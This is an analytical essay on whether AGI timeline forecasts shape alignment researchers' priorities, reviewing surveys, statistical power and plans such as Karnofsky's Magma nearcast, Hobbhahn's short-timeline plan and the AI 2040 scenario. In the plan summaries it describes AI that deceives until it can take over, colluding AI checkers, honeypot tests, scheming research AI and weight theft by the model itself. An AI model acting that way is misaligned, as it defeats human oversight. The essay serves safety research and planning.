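Respondents then said whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("Much less") to +2 ("Much more"). They most wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state (average +0.78, with 43 of the 59 in favour). "Better futures" work, which aims to make the future good, not only avoid disaster, scored +0.51. Preventing a takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14.

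That last average combines opposing views. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for preventing misaligned takeover, while people who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The median and quartiles imply that the earlier group had between 15 and 29 members. The direction of the split is more believable than its size, because if answers within each group varied by about one point, the gap between the two averages has a margin of error of at least half a point, on a scale where "Much more" is two points above neutral.

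The split also concerns how much alignment work people want, not which kind. Someone who wants more money spent on preventing misaligned takeover might want it to go to monitoring coding agents or to deciding whose wishes an AI should follow. Construal-level theory makes a prediction about which kind of work people favour, but the organisers did not ask about that.

The organisers compared the two groups only on misaligned takeover. It would be more useful to know whether support for "better futures" rose with later timelines, because that is the survey category most directly about values. Even a clear split would be ambiguous, since Forethought's argument about leverage also gives people with long timelines a practical reason to favour such work.

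Another question, which came closer to asking about kinds of work, let respondents pick up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. They favoured advocacy, policy and US-China relations. Only about nine of the 58 who answered (15%) picked technical AI safety research. If the sample were split into equal halves by timeline, the difference between the halves would be statistically significant only if at least eight of those nine were in the same half.

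Respondents with shorter timelines also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk (r = −0.25). With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.48 to 0.01, so there may be no relationship. If there is one, it offers a simple explanation for the split over misaligned takeover, since people who think a disaster is more likely have more reason to spend money on preventing it. The risk estimates could also come first, or an alarming new model might lead someone to raise their risk estimate and shorten their timeline at the same time.

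### Why 2032 and 2033 are hard to tell apart

The division between the two groups is less meaningful because the definition of AGI included physical jobs. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if the definition had covered only work done on a computer. Two people with the same expectations about AI research could therefore be in different groups because they disagree about progress in robotics.

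Few people in the later group had long timelines by the standards of the wider debate. About 73% of all respondents expected AGI by the end of 2035. By contrast, in a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, the middle half of the median dates for full automation ranged from about 2045 to after 2120.

This range is too narrow for construal-level theory to explain much. In February 2026, the quartiles of the summit's answers were about five and ten years away. In the large replication, the step from one day to one year produced an effect of 0.08. If psychological distance grows with the logarithm of time, doubling from five to ten years is about an eighth of that step. The expected effect would be about 0.01, which is far too small to account for a visible split over misaligned takeover.

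The answers are also ten months old. Several forecasters have since moved their dates earlier because of the faster progress that METR reported in November, and some respondents in the later group may now belong in the earlier one. Surveying the same 59 people again would show whether those whose dates moved also changed their priorities.

### Who was invited

Critics objected to calling the respondents leaders of the field. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, and guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another listed five groups with distinct views, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

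The first critic also pointed out that the organisers' reading list included several widely read memos arguing for more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, and that the survey then found attendees wanted more of this work. The organisers agreed that the memos had influenced the answers, but thought the effect was smaller than the critic suggested. They said that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

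The wording of the question may also have affected the answers. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one problem means less for another, while others may have wanted more for every problem. A score of −0.14 for misaligned takeover could mean that respondents think the problem already gets its fair share, rather than that it is unimportant.

The split by timeline may also reflect who attends such a summit. People who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career of AI safety, and people worried about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would seldom attend. Someone with a later timeline who does attend has probably come for another reason, such as a fear of authoritarian government or an interest in the long-term future. If so, the group with later timelines would want less spent on misaligned takeover even if nobody's timeline had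 ever influenced their priorities. This explanation fits the result at least as well as any other.

### AE Studio's survey of 2024

Berg and colleagues at the company AE Studio surveyed roughly 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on LessWrong. The researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). They were less enthusiastic about prosaic alignment, which assumes that developers will build advanced AI by methods like today's, less still about getting AI to solve alignment, and least about theoretical approaches.

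Most of the same researchers did not expect AGI within five years, so short timelines can't explain their preference for hands-on work. The minority who did expect AGI that soon may have liked theory even less, so timelines and research preferences could still be correlated. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because the progress is more direct, measurable and prestigious in the short term. A researcher who needs a publication this year has that incentive regardless of when AGI arrives.

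Respondents also wrongly predicted that their colleagues expected AGI within five years. This makes it harder to compare people's timelines with their projects, because they may plan around the date they think others expect. A student who expects AGI in 2045 could still choose a six-month project because they assume supervisors and funders are in a hurry.

*alignment survey dashboard*, an online repository, holds the anonymised answers and the code for analysing them. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of timelines with preferred approaches, although it would take an afternoon. The relevant items are:

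- agreement, on a five-point scale, that AGI will arrive within five years, and a similar item about superintelligent AI
- ratings of how promising each group of research approaches is, from "very unpromising" to "very promising"
- agreement that current research covers the range of plausible approaches to alignment

The survey item on coverage comes closest to measuring what people think alignment requires, because someone who thinks the field has left out whole approaches may think alignment needs more than the field is attempting. The item on whether research is on track to solve alignment before AGI would be a misleading measure. An earlier AGI leaves less time for research, so people with short timelines should be more pessimistic even if they agree with everyone else about what alignment requires.

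The comparison would still not test the hypothesis very well. Agreement on a five-point scale cannot distinguish someone who expects AGI in 2031 from someone who expects it in 2060. One research category groups value alignment with detecting deception and editing models, so it mixes ends with means. The theoretical category includes work on provably safe designs and on AI that accepts correction, which is abstract but mostly about means. At best, the data could show whether people with short timelines dislike theoretical research.

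Some readers also disputed the sample. AE Studio gave $40 to a charity for each eligible respondent, and one participant had filled in the survey mainly to help AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money. Another reader expected the respondents to be fairly junior. AE Studio replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Experience seems to matter for some views. One reader found that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported pausing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not.

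### Reasons researchers give

Interviews can reveal why someone prefers a line of work, which ratings cannot. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The experts were asked when they expected human-level AI and which research was most likely to reduce existential risk, but McLean did not compare the two sets of answers.

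Two of the interviews nevertheless show different ways that time can affect priorities. Ajeya Cotra wanted black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it, to get more effort relative to interpretability. Cotra thought that evaluations could provide up to 85% of what is needed and that breakthroughs in interpretability might in principle provide all of it, but added, "I don't think we necessarily have the time." Cotra therefore prioritised evaluations because time might be short, while admitting that they would not provide everything alignment requires.

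Evan Hubinger also favoured experiments, but because the models had improved. Hubinger argued that theory was the best researchers could do when they had no capable general-purpose models to study. This argument depends on the technology that exists today and would hold whether the transition came in 2029 or 2046. Hubinger also claimed that only interpretability can reliably rule out deception by an AI system, and did not base this requirement on any date.

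Two other interviewees thought researchers should focus on human-level AI that resembles today's language models, no matter how likely that outcome is, because nobody can study a future kind of system yet. A researcher who follows this advice will work on current models whatever timeline they expect.

No interviewee said that a distant event makes them think about values, but if construal affects researchers, it does so without their noticing, and they will give other reasons for their choices. The interviews show that deadlines and available technology influence some experts, but they can't rule out that psychological distance does too. McLean also notes that nobody from MIRI, an organisation long associated with theoretical work on alignment, was available, so the people most likely to defend theory are missing.

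### Surveys that ask half the question

Other surveys have measured timelines or priorities, or combined the two in one question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, most of them academics, how much they agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". On a scale from 1 to 5, academics averaged 3.18 and safety researchers 1.86, a difference of about one standard deviation.

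This statement combines a forecast with a priority, so someone can reject it because they think AGI is near or because they think even a distant AGI deserves attention now. Field's results also probably include only seven safety researchers, since all of their averages are multiples of one seventh, and the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8 standard deviations. Field's data on "timelines" do not help, because they record when people want AGI to be built, not when they expect it.

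Another of Field's results supports the explanation based on known technology. Safety researchers agreed more than academics that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI (3.57 compared with 2.40). So the people least inclined to dismiss AGI as remote also expected it to be more like familiar systems. That expectation is a reason to study current models whether or not the date matters.

*Expert Survey*, a 2025 survey of 53 specialists, has better data on priorities. Six of the ten research areas that respondents rated most promising involved evaluating dangerous capabilities, and traditional machine learning theory came near the bottom. But managing conflicts between different values came tenth of 105, ahead of methods for controlling untrusted models. The four respondents who rated it gave it an average of 4.5 out of 5 for importance and 4.0 for tractability. With so few ratings,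 the exact rank means little, but these experts evidently thought questions about values were worth studying even if transformative AI could arrive soon.

The survey defined tractability as whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. Its designers acknowledge that this puts slow research at a disadvantage. The same definition would help in a survey about timelines, though, because everyone has to imagine the same budget and the same two years. A researcher who expects AGI in 2046 can't rate a project as more tractable just because there is more time to finish it. Adding one question about the respondent's own forecast would make the survey a fairly good test of how timelines affect views on alignment research.

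Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, reports polls that are mostly about values in *what is the alignment community thinking* (2026). In its public poll, 89% of voters agreed that compassion should be among the characteristics that alignment promotes. CaML had asked voters to read forward-looking statements as being about roughly the next two years unless told otherwise, so a short horizon did not stop them from endorsing a value. However, voters could agree without having to give up any other work.

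Answers to the polls also depend strongly on who is recruited. One statement was that, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) matters more than work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to 5, the public averaged −1.2 and a panel of 14 researchers averaged +1.2. The gap is about three-quarters of the panel's standard deviation and more than nine times the effect of distance in the large replication. CaML warns that the panel was probably more interested in s-risks and animals than alignment researchers in general.

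People can also share a timeline but have different priorities. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of people who work in US national security, the median best guess for AGI was 2032, within a year of the summit's median. But 72% of respondents put hostile uses of AI, such as creating biological or cyber weapons, among their top three threats. The two surveys had different questions about priorities, and AGI may not have meant the same thing in both. Even so, a person's profession seems to predict their concerns better than their timeline does.

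### How small an effect these surveys could find

A survey can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if the difference is large compared with the random variation in their averages. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, the smallest difference that has an 80% chance of being statistically significant is approximately:

d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

| Sample | Comparison | Smallest reliably detectable d | Chance of detecting d = 0.08 |
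| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field | 7 safety researchers and 55 academics | 1.1 | 5–6% |
| 2026 summit | 29 and 30 people | 0.7 | 6% |
| Berg and colleagues | 62 and 63 people | 0.5 | 7% |
| An imagined survey of 1,000 | Two groups of 500 | 0.18 | 24% |
| An imagined survey of 4,900 | Two groups of 2,450 | 0.08 | 80% |

The percentages in the last column for the three real surveys are barely above the 5% false-positive rate. The table also overstates the real surveys' ability to detect differences, because it assumes an even split for the summit and AE Studio. If only 25 of AE Studio's 125 respondents expected AGI within five years, the smallest reliably detectable difference would rise from 0.5 to about 0.6.

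These surveys are still large enough to detect large differences. A d of 0.7 means a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random person from the other group about 69% of the time. If people in the field with short and long timelines differed that much on the value of theory, AE Studio's data would very probably show it.

Surveys this small exaggerate the differences they detect. With 59 people in two nearly equal groups, a difference must be at least 0.52 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.2, any significant estimate will be more than two and a half times that size.

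Researchers could learn more from the same number of respondents by using each person's exact forecast instead of sorting people into early and late groups. If the forecasts are roughly bell-shaped, splitting them at the median loses about as much information as discarding a third of the sample.

Asking each person twice would help much more. In a test that changes the arrival date but not the time available, each researcher could rate the same projects for both dates. If the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.8, about 490 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.08, instead of 4,900. But respondents who saw both dates could easily guess what the survey was about. Some would give identical ratings to seem consistent, and others would change their ratings because they thought they were expected to. Leaving several weeks between the two questionnaires would reduce that problem,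 but a new model might come out in the meantime.

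## Plans that assume an early or a late transition

A few people have written plans for both an early and a late transition. Differences between one author's plans can't be explained by temperament or training, which stay the same. The comparison is still rough, because a later date in these plans usually also means more time for the work. But some authors plan for a date they don't expect, which helps separate the date they plan for from the date they believe in.

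### Karnofsky's nearcasts

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know which actions would make the arrival of transformative AI go better. It might be decades away, and many actions that would help if it unfolded one way would do harm if it unfolded another. Karnofsky dealt with this uncertainty by nearcasting, which means answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. He adapted the term from "nowcasting", which means estimating who would win an election if people voted today.

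People can nearcast without believing that transformative AI is near. Karnofsky thought they might learn more by repeatedly asking what to do if it were about to arrive, and seeing how the answers change, than by refining one answer based on a best guess of, say, thirty years. A nearcast also gives planners a starting point for asking how a later world would differ. Early arrival is the easiest case to picture, and arguably the most dangerous because people would have the least time to react.

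The series follows an imaginary company called Magma, which Karnofsky borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within a year. They train it on many kinds of task using human feedback, rewarding behaviour they like, but can't see much of what goes on inside it. Their competitors are far enough behind, or careful enough, that Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer. Karnofsky also assumes that ordinary training would produce systems that try to overpower humanity, and that punishing bad behaviour would teach them to wait until they could get away with it.

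Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, works out what Magma could do. If it deploys its AI, it may cause a catastrophe itself, and if it holds back, a less careful company may cause one. Magma therefore wants systems safe enough to help it patch security holes, do alignment research and help governments enforce agreements. Its main measures are:

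- judging the AI's work accurately, for example by splitting a task into pieces small enough to check
- searching for unusual inputs that make the AI misbehave, and training it not to
- closing security holes, and choosing supervisors who are hard to manipulate
- testing constantly, including audits that put 100 times the normal effort into examining one piece of code

In one test, Magma puts an AI in a virtual environment that the AI could take over. Magma promises to spend $10 million running the environment and then shut everything down, whatever the AI does. An AI that wants control therefore has a reason to take it there, and doing so would warn Magma. Magma also has different AI systems check one another. This could fail if the systems collude, or if people can't tell which system is right when two disagree.

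### Where the questions about values went

In a footnote, Karnofsky contrasts this approach with most earlier writing on alignment, which discussed the challenges of aligning any AI system in the abstract (for example, "It's hard to formalize the values we most care about"). Cotra instead goes "mechanically" through how a company might build powerful AI with today's methods and how that could lead to a takeover.

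Construal-level theory predicts this shift from ends to means as the imagined date comes closer. But the system under discussion changed along with the date. The earlier writers had to cover any AI that anyone might build, while Karnofsky had only one training method to examine.

Magma's plan still includes value alignment, the first property on its list. Karnofsky roughly defines this as pursuing the objectives people would want an AI to pursue if they fully understood what it was doing and how it was reasoning. He calls it the property that most obviously reduces risk, but finds it very unclear how Magma could train for it. People don't know what they would want if they understood far more than they do, so nobody could check whether a system had the property. Training on human feedback also seems more likely to teach an AI to seek approval than to pursue what people would want. Honesty,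 corrigibility (letting people alter the system or shut it down) and legibility (helping people follow its reasoning) look a little easier to train, but Karnofsky would still have Magma try for all four properties.

Karnofsky thinks the question of what people would ultimately want is important, but he postpones most of it. He hopes that AI systems that keep one another in check will eventually create "decisively" aligned ones, which would be safe without those checks. If only extraordinarily capable systems can do that, Magma, his hypothetical AI company, faces many rounds of training slightly stronger AI, each with a new chance of disaster.

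Both reasons for thinking value alignment is hard to train would still apply if Magma had until 2046, although people might by then have a better idea of what they want. The definition refers to what "humans" would want as if they agreed, so the question of whose values count hardly comes up. Karnofsky left the question of what Magma should do with aligned AI to a later part of the series.

Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later, and accepted that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. He thought the least realistic part of this one was that the world stays ordinary until a year before transformative AI, which makes the change too sudden. He was also cautious about the plan, and had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%.

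Two readers published a long response arguing that Magma should choose an end state and work backwards from it. One option was an AI that shares human values so fully that people could hand it control of the future. Another was an AI that doesn't fully share them but accepts correction, which could avoid a catastrophe without anyone first settling what people ultimately want. They also doubted that a small chance of getting caught would deter an AI much from deceiving people. One gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and the other gave it 56%. Both assumed the same company, date and training method, so different expectations about timing probably don't explain the gap.

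### Plans for a short deadline

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research found Karnofsky's list insufficient for the stakes and proposed a fuller one. Hobbhahn imagines a company that fully believes it will build AGI by 2027 and will follow any plan that delays it by no more than three months. Unlike Karnofsky, Hobbhahn expected roughly the date in the plan, as the post's timeline, in which an AI can replace a top researcher in 2027, was Hobbhahn's median.

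Hobbhahn names two things people must achieve to avoid a probable catastrophe. They must keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secure from thieves and from the model itself. They must also ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research is not successfully scheming (getting away with deceiving its overseers in pursuit of other goals). That AI would then do most of the remaining work, perhaps fitting 100 years of human safety research into less than one year.

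These claims about what alignment requires depend on the assumption that nobody will stop racing. Hobbhahn would prefer the world to be much better prepared, and compares the plan to adding brakes to a car without considering airbags or seatbelts. Hobbhahn says the deadline is why fundamental research on understanding and supervising AI gets a low priority. With two or three years left, figuring out the fundamentals first is "too risky of a bet".

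Short timelines are usually linked to hands-on research, but they can also favour conceptual work if AI systems will handle the practical part. Hobbhahn thinks that if AIs will soon be able to run experiments, it might make sense for people to do almost nothing but conceptual work now, and write 100 project proposals for the AIs to carry out. Hobbhahn had not thought this through in detail.

Plans also depend on assumptions other than the date. A commenter pointed out that Hobbhahn's plan assumes governments will not react in time. Someone who expected them to react could accept the 2027 date and still write a very different plan, built around demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, briefings for senior officials and draft proposals for international regulation.

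An early date need not make slow research less valuable either. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that people can still usefully start such research because early AI systems that can do research could continue it. David Manheim agreed in a comment, adding that superintelligence could still be far off when an early form of AGI arrives, and that aligning the early AGI doesn't necessarily help with aligning superintelligence. On that view, a plan that succeeds by Hobbhahn's standard might make almost no progress on aligning superintelligence, which is the harder problem.

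### Plans that make the transition late

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is the clearest case of one person planning for different amounts of time. It sorts plans by political will, and therefore by how much time there is for safety work. Plan A has strong international cooperation and ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its own lead of two to nine months and aims for a quick and possibly "janky" handoff to AI systems. Plan D has only a small team inside a company, with limited computing power.

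A group that includes Greenblatt then worked out the ten-year version in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The scenario describes how the US and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Tremlett (2026), in a discussion thread also titled *AI 2040*, names six authors, including Greenblatt, Lifland and Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had also helped to write *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of a fast and dangerous transition. The group recommends the delay to 2040 but does not predict it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready.

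A plan for a distant date can still be concrete. The AI Futures Project's plan reaches to 2040, 14 years away, but the group says it wanted to work things out step by step instead of relying on "high-level abstractions like doom or utopia". The measures include banning rapid jumps in capability driven by automated AI research, and publishing what goes on in the data centres that train frontier models, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo.

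Questions about values come up mostly in the epilogue, which divides rights to space among everyone alive and forbids slavery and torture. A supplement to the scenario acknowledges that defining either one exactly might take a superintelligent AI, and one reader thought this caused problems for the rest of the scenario. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one author replied that AIs might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all such problems, and that leaving the problems mostly to them was right. The author agreed that making AIs that good at philosophy may be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully.

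The same reply compares a short lead with a long one. The project's alignment roadmap assumes Plan C, which allows much less time than Plan A. Under Plan A, many people would have years of access to AI systems of roughly human ability, and would hopefully make progress on the problem themselves. Both plans require AIs that are competent at philosophy, and the extra time in Plan A affects only how long people have to help produce them, as a later deadline would.

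A short lead also changes which risks seem worth taking. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* discusses when a company with a Plan C lead should pause. The roadmap favours accepting some risk of losing control at the earlier stages, to save time for making the eventual handoff safe. This means continuing past one natural point to pause, when the company might no longer be able to control a smarter AI.

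*AI 2040* also sketches a Plan S, which freezes AI capabilities and could postpone superintelligence for decades. Readers disagreed about how to use the extra decades. One wanted to make people more intelligent, because we might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. Even this reader, who advocated the longest delay, would then leave most of the remaining questions, including the hardest, to "smarter and wiser future people" instead of better AIs. An author replied that raising everyone's intelligence that much was almost impossible within 30 years, and that public debate and lie detectors might improve too.

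Plan S is much less detailed than Plan A, and its author admits to having "trailed off" in writing it. Plan A got more detail because it was the main scenario, not because Plan S assumes a more distant transition. The author also admits to trailing off in Plan B, which has a shorter lead than Plan A in Greenblatt's scheme.

| Plan | Assumed date or lead | What counts as success | Left for later |
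| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Transformative AI possible within a year; 6 to 24 months of delay | AI that helps the company's safety goals and is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | AI that is safe without constant checks |
| Hobbhahn, 2025 | AI replaces a top researcher by 2027; at most 3 months of delay | Secure weights, and a first research AI that isn't successfully scheming | Aligning more capable successors |
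| Plan C, from Greenblatt | A company's lead of 2 to 9 months | A quick handoff to AIs, safe enough even if rough | Most further alignment work |
| Plan A, from *AI 2040* | Superintelligence delayed from 2030 to 2040 | People have had years to work on alignment before handing over | Most philosophical questions |
| Plan S, from AI Futures Project | AI frozen, perhaps for decades | A world better prepared to build superintelligence | How to build it, and perhaps whether to |

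Plans for a transition that comes late without a treaty are harder to find. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* argues that people should also work on what would save humanity if AGI came in 20 or 50 years. *Preparing despite uncertainty* considers which challenges would still matter if AGI took 30 years instead of three, and argues that narrower systems would change institutions, incentives and values long before then. This gives people with long timelines a practical reason to care about values now, because if they waited until the end to decide what AI should be for, it would already have influenced what people want for three decades.

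Construal-level theory implies that people should prefer long shots when the payoff is distant. *Whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline*, which compares the two cases for AI governance, instead suggests taking more risks when time is short. A funder with plenty of time can wait a couple of years for better founders before starting an organisation, but with little time, the cautious choice may come too late to help. The simple model of an untested research approach matched the theory, favouring long shots on long timelines, so the advice seems to depend on whether the safe option would still work by the deadline.

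### Does an early date make for clearer thinking?

In 2026 Greenblatt commented on Ord's essay, arguing that most people should focus on short timelines. Most of the reasons were about leverage, but one was that people find it easier to think concretely, in what Hanson calls "near mode", when they target an early transition. Greenblatt expected this to have "a bunch of benefits", mostly by reducing cognitive biases, but did not say which ones. According to Wiblin, Ord agrees that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but still wants a balanced portfolio.

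*Near-mode thinking on AI* (2024) best illustrates the benefit. In it, a researcher describes moving from general arguments about AI risk to designing tests for specific models. The researcher had been confident that AI would by default play along with its training until it could take over, but became less confident after listing what a language model would need to do this, such as knowing that it was in training and never revealing its plan in writing. The researcher also began to take automated alignment research seriously after sketching how a company might attempt it with GPT-4.

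This fits the theory's claim that people are overconfident when they leave out details. But the account attributes the change to a new kind of work and doesn't mention a new forecast. A researcher with a median of 2046 who took the same job would have had to list the same prerequisites.

Thinking concretely can also lead to errors. The writer had underestimated AI's chances at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2024 a Google DeepMind system came within a point of gold. The writer was surprised by how specialised the system was, and concluded that its success hadn't required a stronger general model. A year later, general-purpose language models reached gold-medal scores, which made the detail about specialisation out of date.

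The methods in alignment plans go out of date sooner than the broad aims. Hobbhahn's plan and Karnofsky's, which is less than three years older, both include security, testing for deception and using AI for alignment research. But Hobbhahn's first line of defence is to keep models reasoning in text that people can read, and to monitor it closely, while Karnofsky's plan did not depend on this at all. Trope and Liberman give the longer life of broad aims as the reason people should think abstractly about distant events. Ord applies the same reasoning to 2035, by when today's leading AI companies may have collapsed and China may have overtaken the US in chips. He advises people planning for 2035 to be less enthusiastic about approaches tailored to today's conditions.

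A vivid plan may also persuade people more than it should. The two readers who extended Karnofsky's scenario thought such exercises were useful, but warned that any one story is unlikely to match reality and that people will take them too seriously.

The experiments give little support to the claim that the date itself produces near mode. In the large replication, changing the date barely altered how people described chores, though a related test showed that people can think concretely when told to. The experiments didn't measure how well people planned, so they can't show whether near mode improves a plan. But they suggest that a planner who wants to think concretely can just decide to, as Greenblatt and five co-authors did for 2040.

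Greenblatt's claim is more convincing as a point about information. Someone planning for 2028 can name the companies, training methods and officials in charge and get most of them right, while someone planning for 2040 has to invent them. That is a good reason to expect better plans for early dates, even if psychological distance has no effect. But planners who know these details can still neglect purposes, as the theory predicts they will for near events.

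## Research agendas compared across people with different timelines

Few alignment researchers write separate plans for early and late arrival of transformative AI. Most pursue one agenda for years, with a rough idea of when it will arrive. If the hypothesis is right, researchers who expect it late should tend towards abstract work, and those who expect it soon towards concrete work.

### Four combinations

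Some people fit this pattern. Hobbhahn, whose median forecast is 2027, prioritizes monitoring and security. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher, is developing a theory of what agents are. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she thought AI capable of threatening humanity's existence was still "multiple decades" away. In 2025 she thought it more likely than not that people had over 15 years left.

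Other researchers don't fit this pattern because they combine short timelines with theoretical work, or long timelines with practical recommendations. Abram Demski also works on agent foundations, the theoretical study of goals, agency and reasoning. But in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Demski from 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reports that Demski put the chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029 at roughly 50%. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI's transformative effects will take decades, yet it recommends practical measures such as audits.

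In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen gives a median of about 2075 for AGI, later than any of the others. Besides the usual alignment research, he recommends finding ways to make people more intelligent, which is a practical project rather than a theory of AI.

| Timeline | Mostly abstract work | Mostly concrete work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short (about five years or less) | Demski: about 50% by 2029; theory for a safer kind of AI | Hobbhahn: median 2027; monitoring and security |
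| Long (fifteen years or more) | Kosoy: probably over 15 years; a mathematical theory of agents | Narayanan and Kapoor: decades until the main effects; audits and resilience. Benson-Tilsen: median about 2075; raising human intelligence |

The cases of Hobbhahn and Kosoy support the hypothesis, and the other four count against it. All six were hand-picked, so they show that each combination exists but not how common it is.

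Even if long timelines do lead people to more abstract work, there would be many exceptions. Suppose half of researchers have long timelines and half do abstract work. If long timelines made people's work more abstract by 0.7 standard deviations, about 36% of researchers would still combine long timelines with concrete work or short timelines with abstract work. With an effect of 0.08, the figure in the large replication, 48% would. The reasons people give for their agendas are more informative than these combinations, because they show whether the choice of agenda depends on the expected date.

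### Two theorists who disagree about the date

Kosoy thinks people will need AI systems powerful enough to defend them against dangerous ones. These systems would have to make long-term plans in situations very unlike their training data, and nobody knows whether current methods would keep them aligned. Human values would also be hard to arrive at by chance, because they include specific things like friendship and beauty that evolution happened to produce in one species. Evolution reached capable minds by brute force, but Kosoy sees no similar process that would lead a mind towards human values. She therefore thinks trial and error could easily make AI very capable long before anyone knows how to align it.

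She proposes finding a formal definition of an agent and working out what follows from it. She starts from the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and adds what is missing. One addition, infra-Bayesianism, concerns how an agent should act when none of its models of the world is exactly right. She wants the theory to cover humans too, so that it can describe how an AI system might learn their values.

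This argument depends mostly on how hard the problem is. Kosoy also argues that today's algorithms may not be the ones that lead to AGI. The date matters much less to her. She calls the theory the key "practically in any world", and says that regulation to delay AI would only provide time to finish it. She does need some time, though, and MIRI, which had supported her work, turned to policy because it thought too little time was left for theory. In a 2025 discussion of a two-year timeline, Kosoy wrote that no method was likely to make much difference in that time. Someone who considers the early scenarios hopeless has a good reason to work on the late ones, whatever she expects either to look like.

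Demski expects superintelligence much sooner but has a similar view of what alignment requires. In the debate, Demski argues that companies trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again, but that the first problem people miss in a superintelligent system could kill them. Fixing problems one by one may therefore be enough to build such a system but not to make it safe.

After hearing Kokotajlo discuss a very early transition, Demski wrote down some priorities. One was to develop a safer kind of AI that companies could switch to, which would make it easier for them to take signs of misalignment seriously. The routes ranged from small changes to today's models, through scaling up infra-Bayesianism, to inventing a new theory. Demski wanted people to work on all of them and said the balance between them depended partly on timelines. The expected date therefore affects what Demski would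 prioritize, as the planning models predict, but seems to have little effect on what Demski thinks alignment requires.

Demski's timeline is also unusually changeable. Demski reports a median time to superintelligence of decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen, but under ten years after talking to Kokotajlo. This is less erratic than it sounds, because Demski thinks companies can't keep increasing their spending on computing at the present rate beyond about 2030, so if superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, its chance of arriving in any given year falls sharply.

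A forecast that puts about half its probability in the next few years and spreads the rest over later decades has a very unstable median. Suppose Demski gives a 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2029 and, if it hasn't arrived by then, a 2% chance in each later year that it arrives. If a single conversation lowers the first figure to 25%, the median moves from 2029 to about 2050. Because the median can change so easily, it is unlikely to be what keeps Demski working on theory.

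### When a different date would change little

John Wentworth, another theorist, has said directly what a short timeline would change. He is not in the table because *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) gives no forecast. His plan is to understand abstraction well enough to find an AI system's own concepts, pick one that would make a good goal, and redirect the system's planning towards it.

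The plan relies on very different minds summarising the world in the same way. Wentworth's example is a box of gas. Collisions between molecules magnify any uncertainty about their motion until almost everything an observer knew about them is useless. After a short time, only the total energy, number of molecules and volume help to predict what the gas will do. This is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it depends on the gas, not the observer. Wentworth hopes to find similar laws for more complicated things, partly by studying physical systems and partly by comparing what different neural networks learn.

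If the transition is near, Wentworth expects to hand some of the work to AI, but people would still need to understand the foundations to distinguish real progress from plausible rubbish. He therefore plans to stay with theory until very late. In *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), he had turned towards building a product and getting feedback from its users because he thought he had solved the main theoretical obstacle, how to handle approximation. By the end of 2025 he was looking for the next theoretical advance. He attributed both changes to the state of the theory rather than to a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive.

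One reader objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human mind, so an AI might not form them naturally. The reader wanted Wentworth to think much more concretely about which goal to give the AI. Wentworth's plan postpones this value-level question until researchers can look inside the system. Kosoy's theory likewise concerns how an AI could learn human values, not whose values it should learn. Both agendas are abstract but mainly about means. This fits poorly with the hypothesis that people who expect transformative AI later will be drawn more to questions about ends. None of the six people in the table has made deciding whose wishes an AI should follow their main task.

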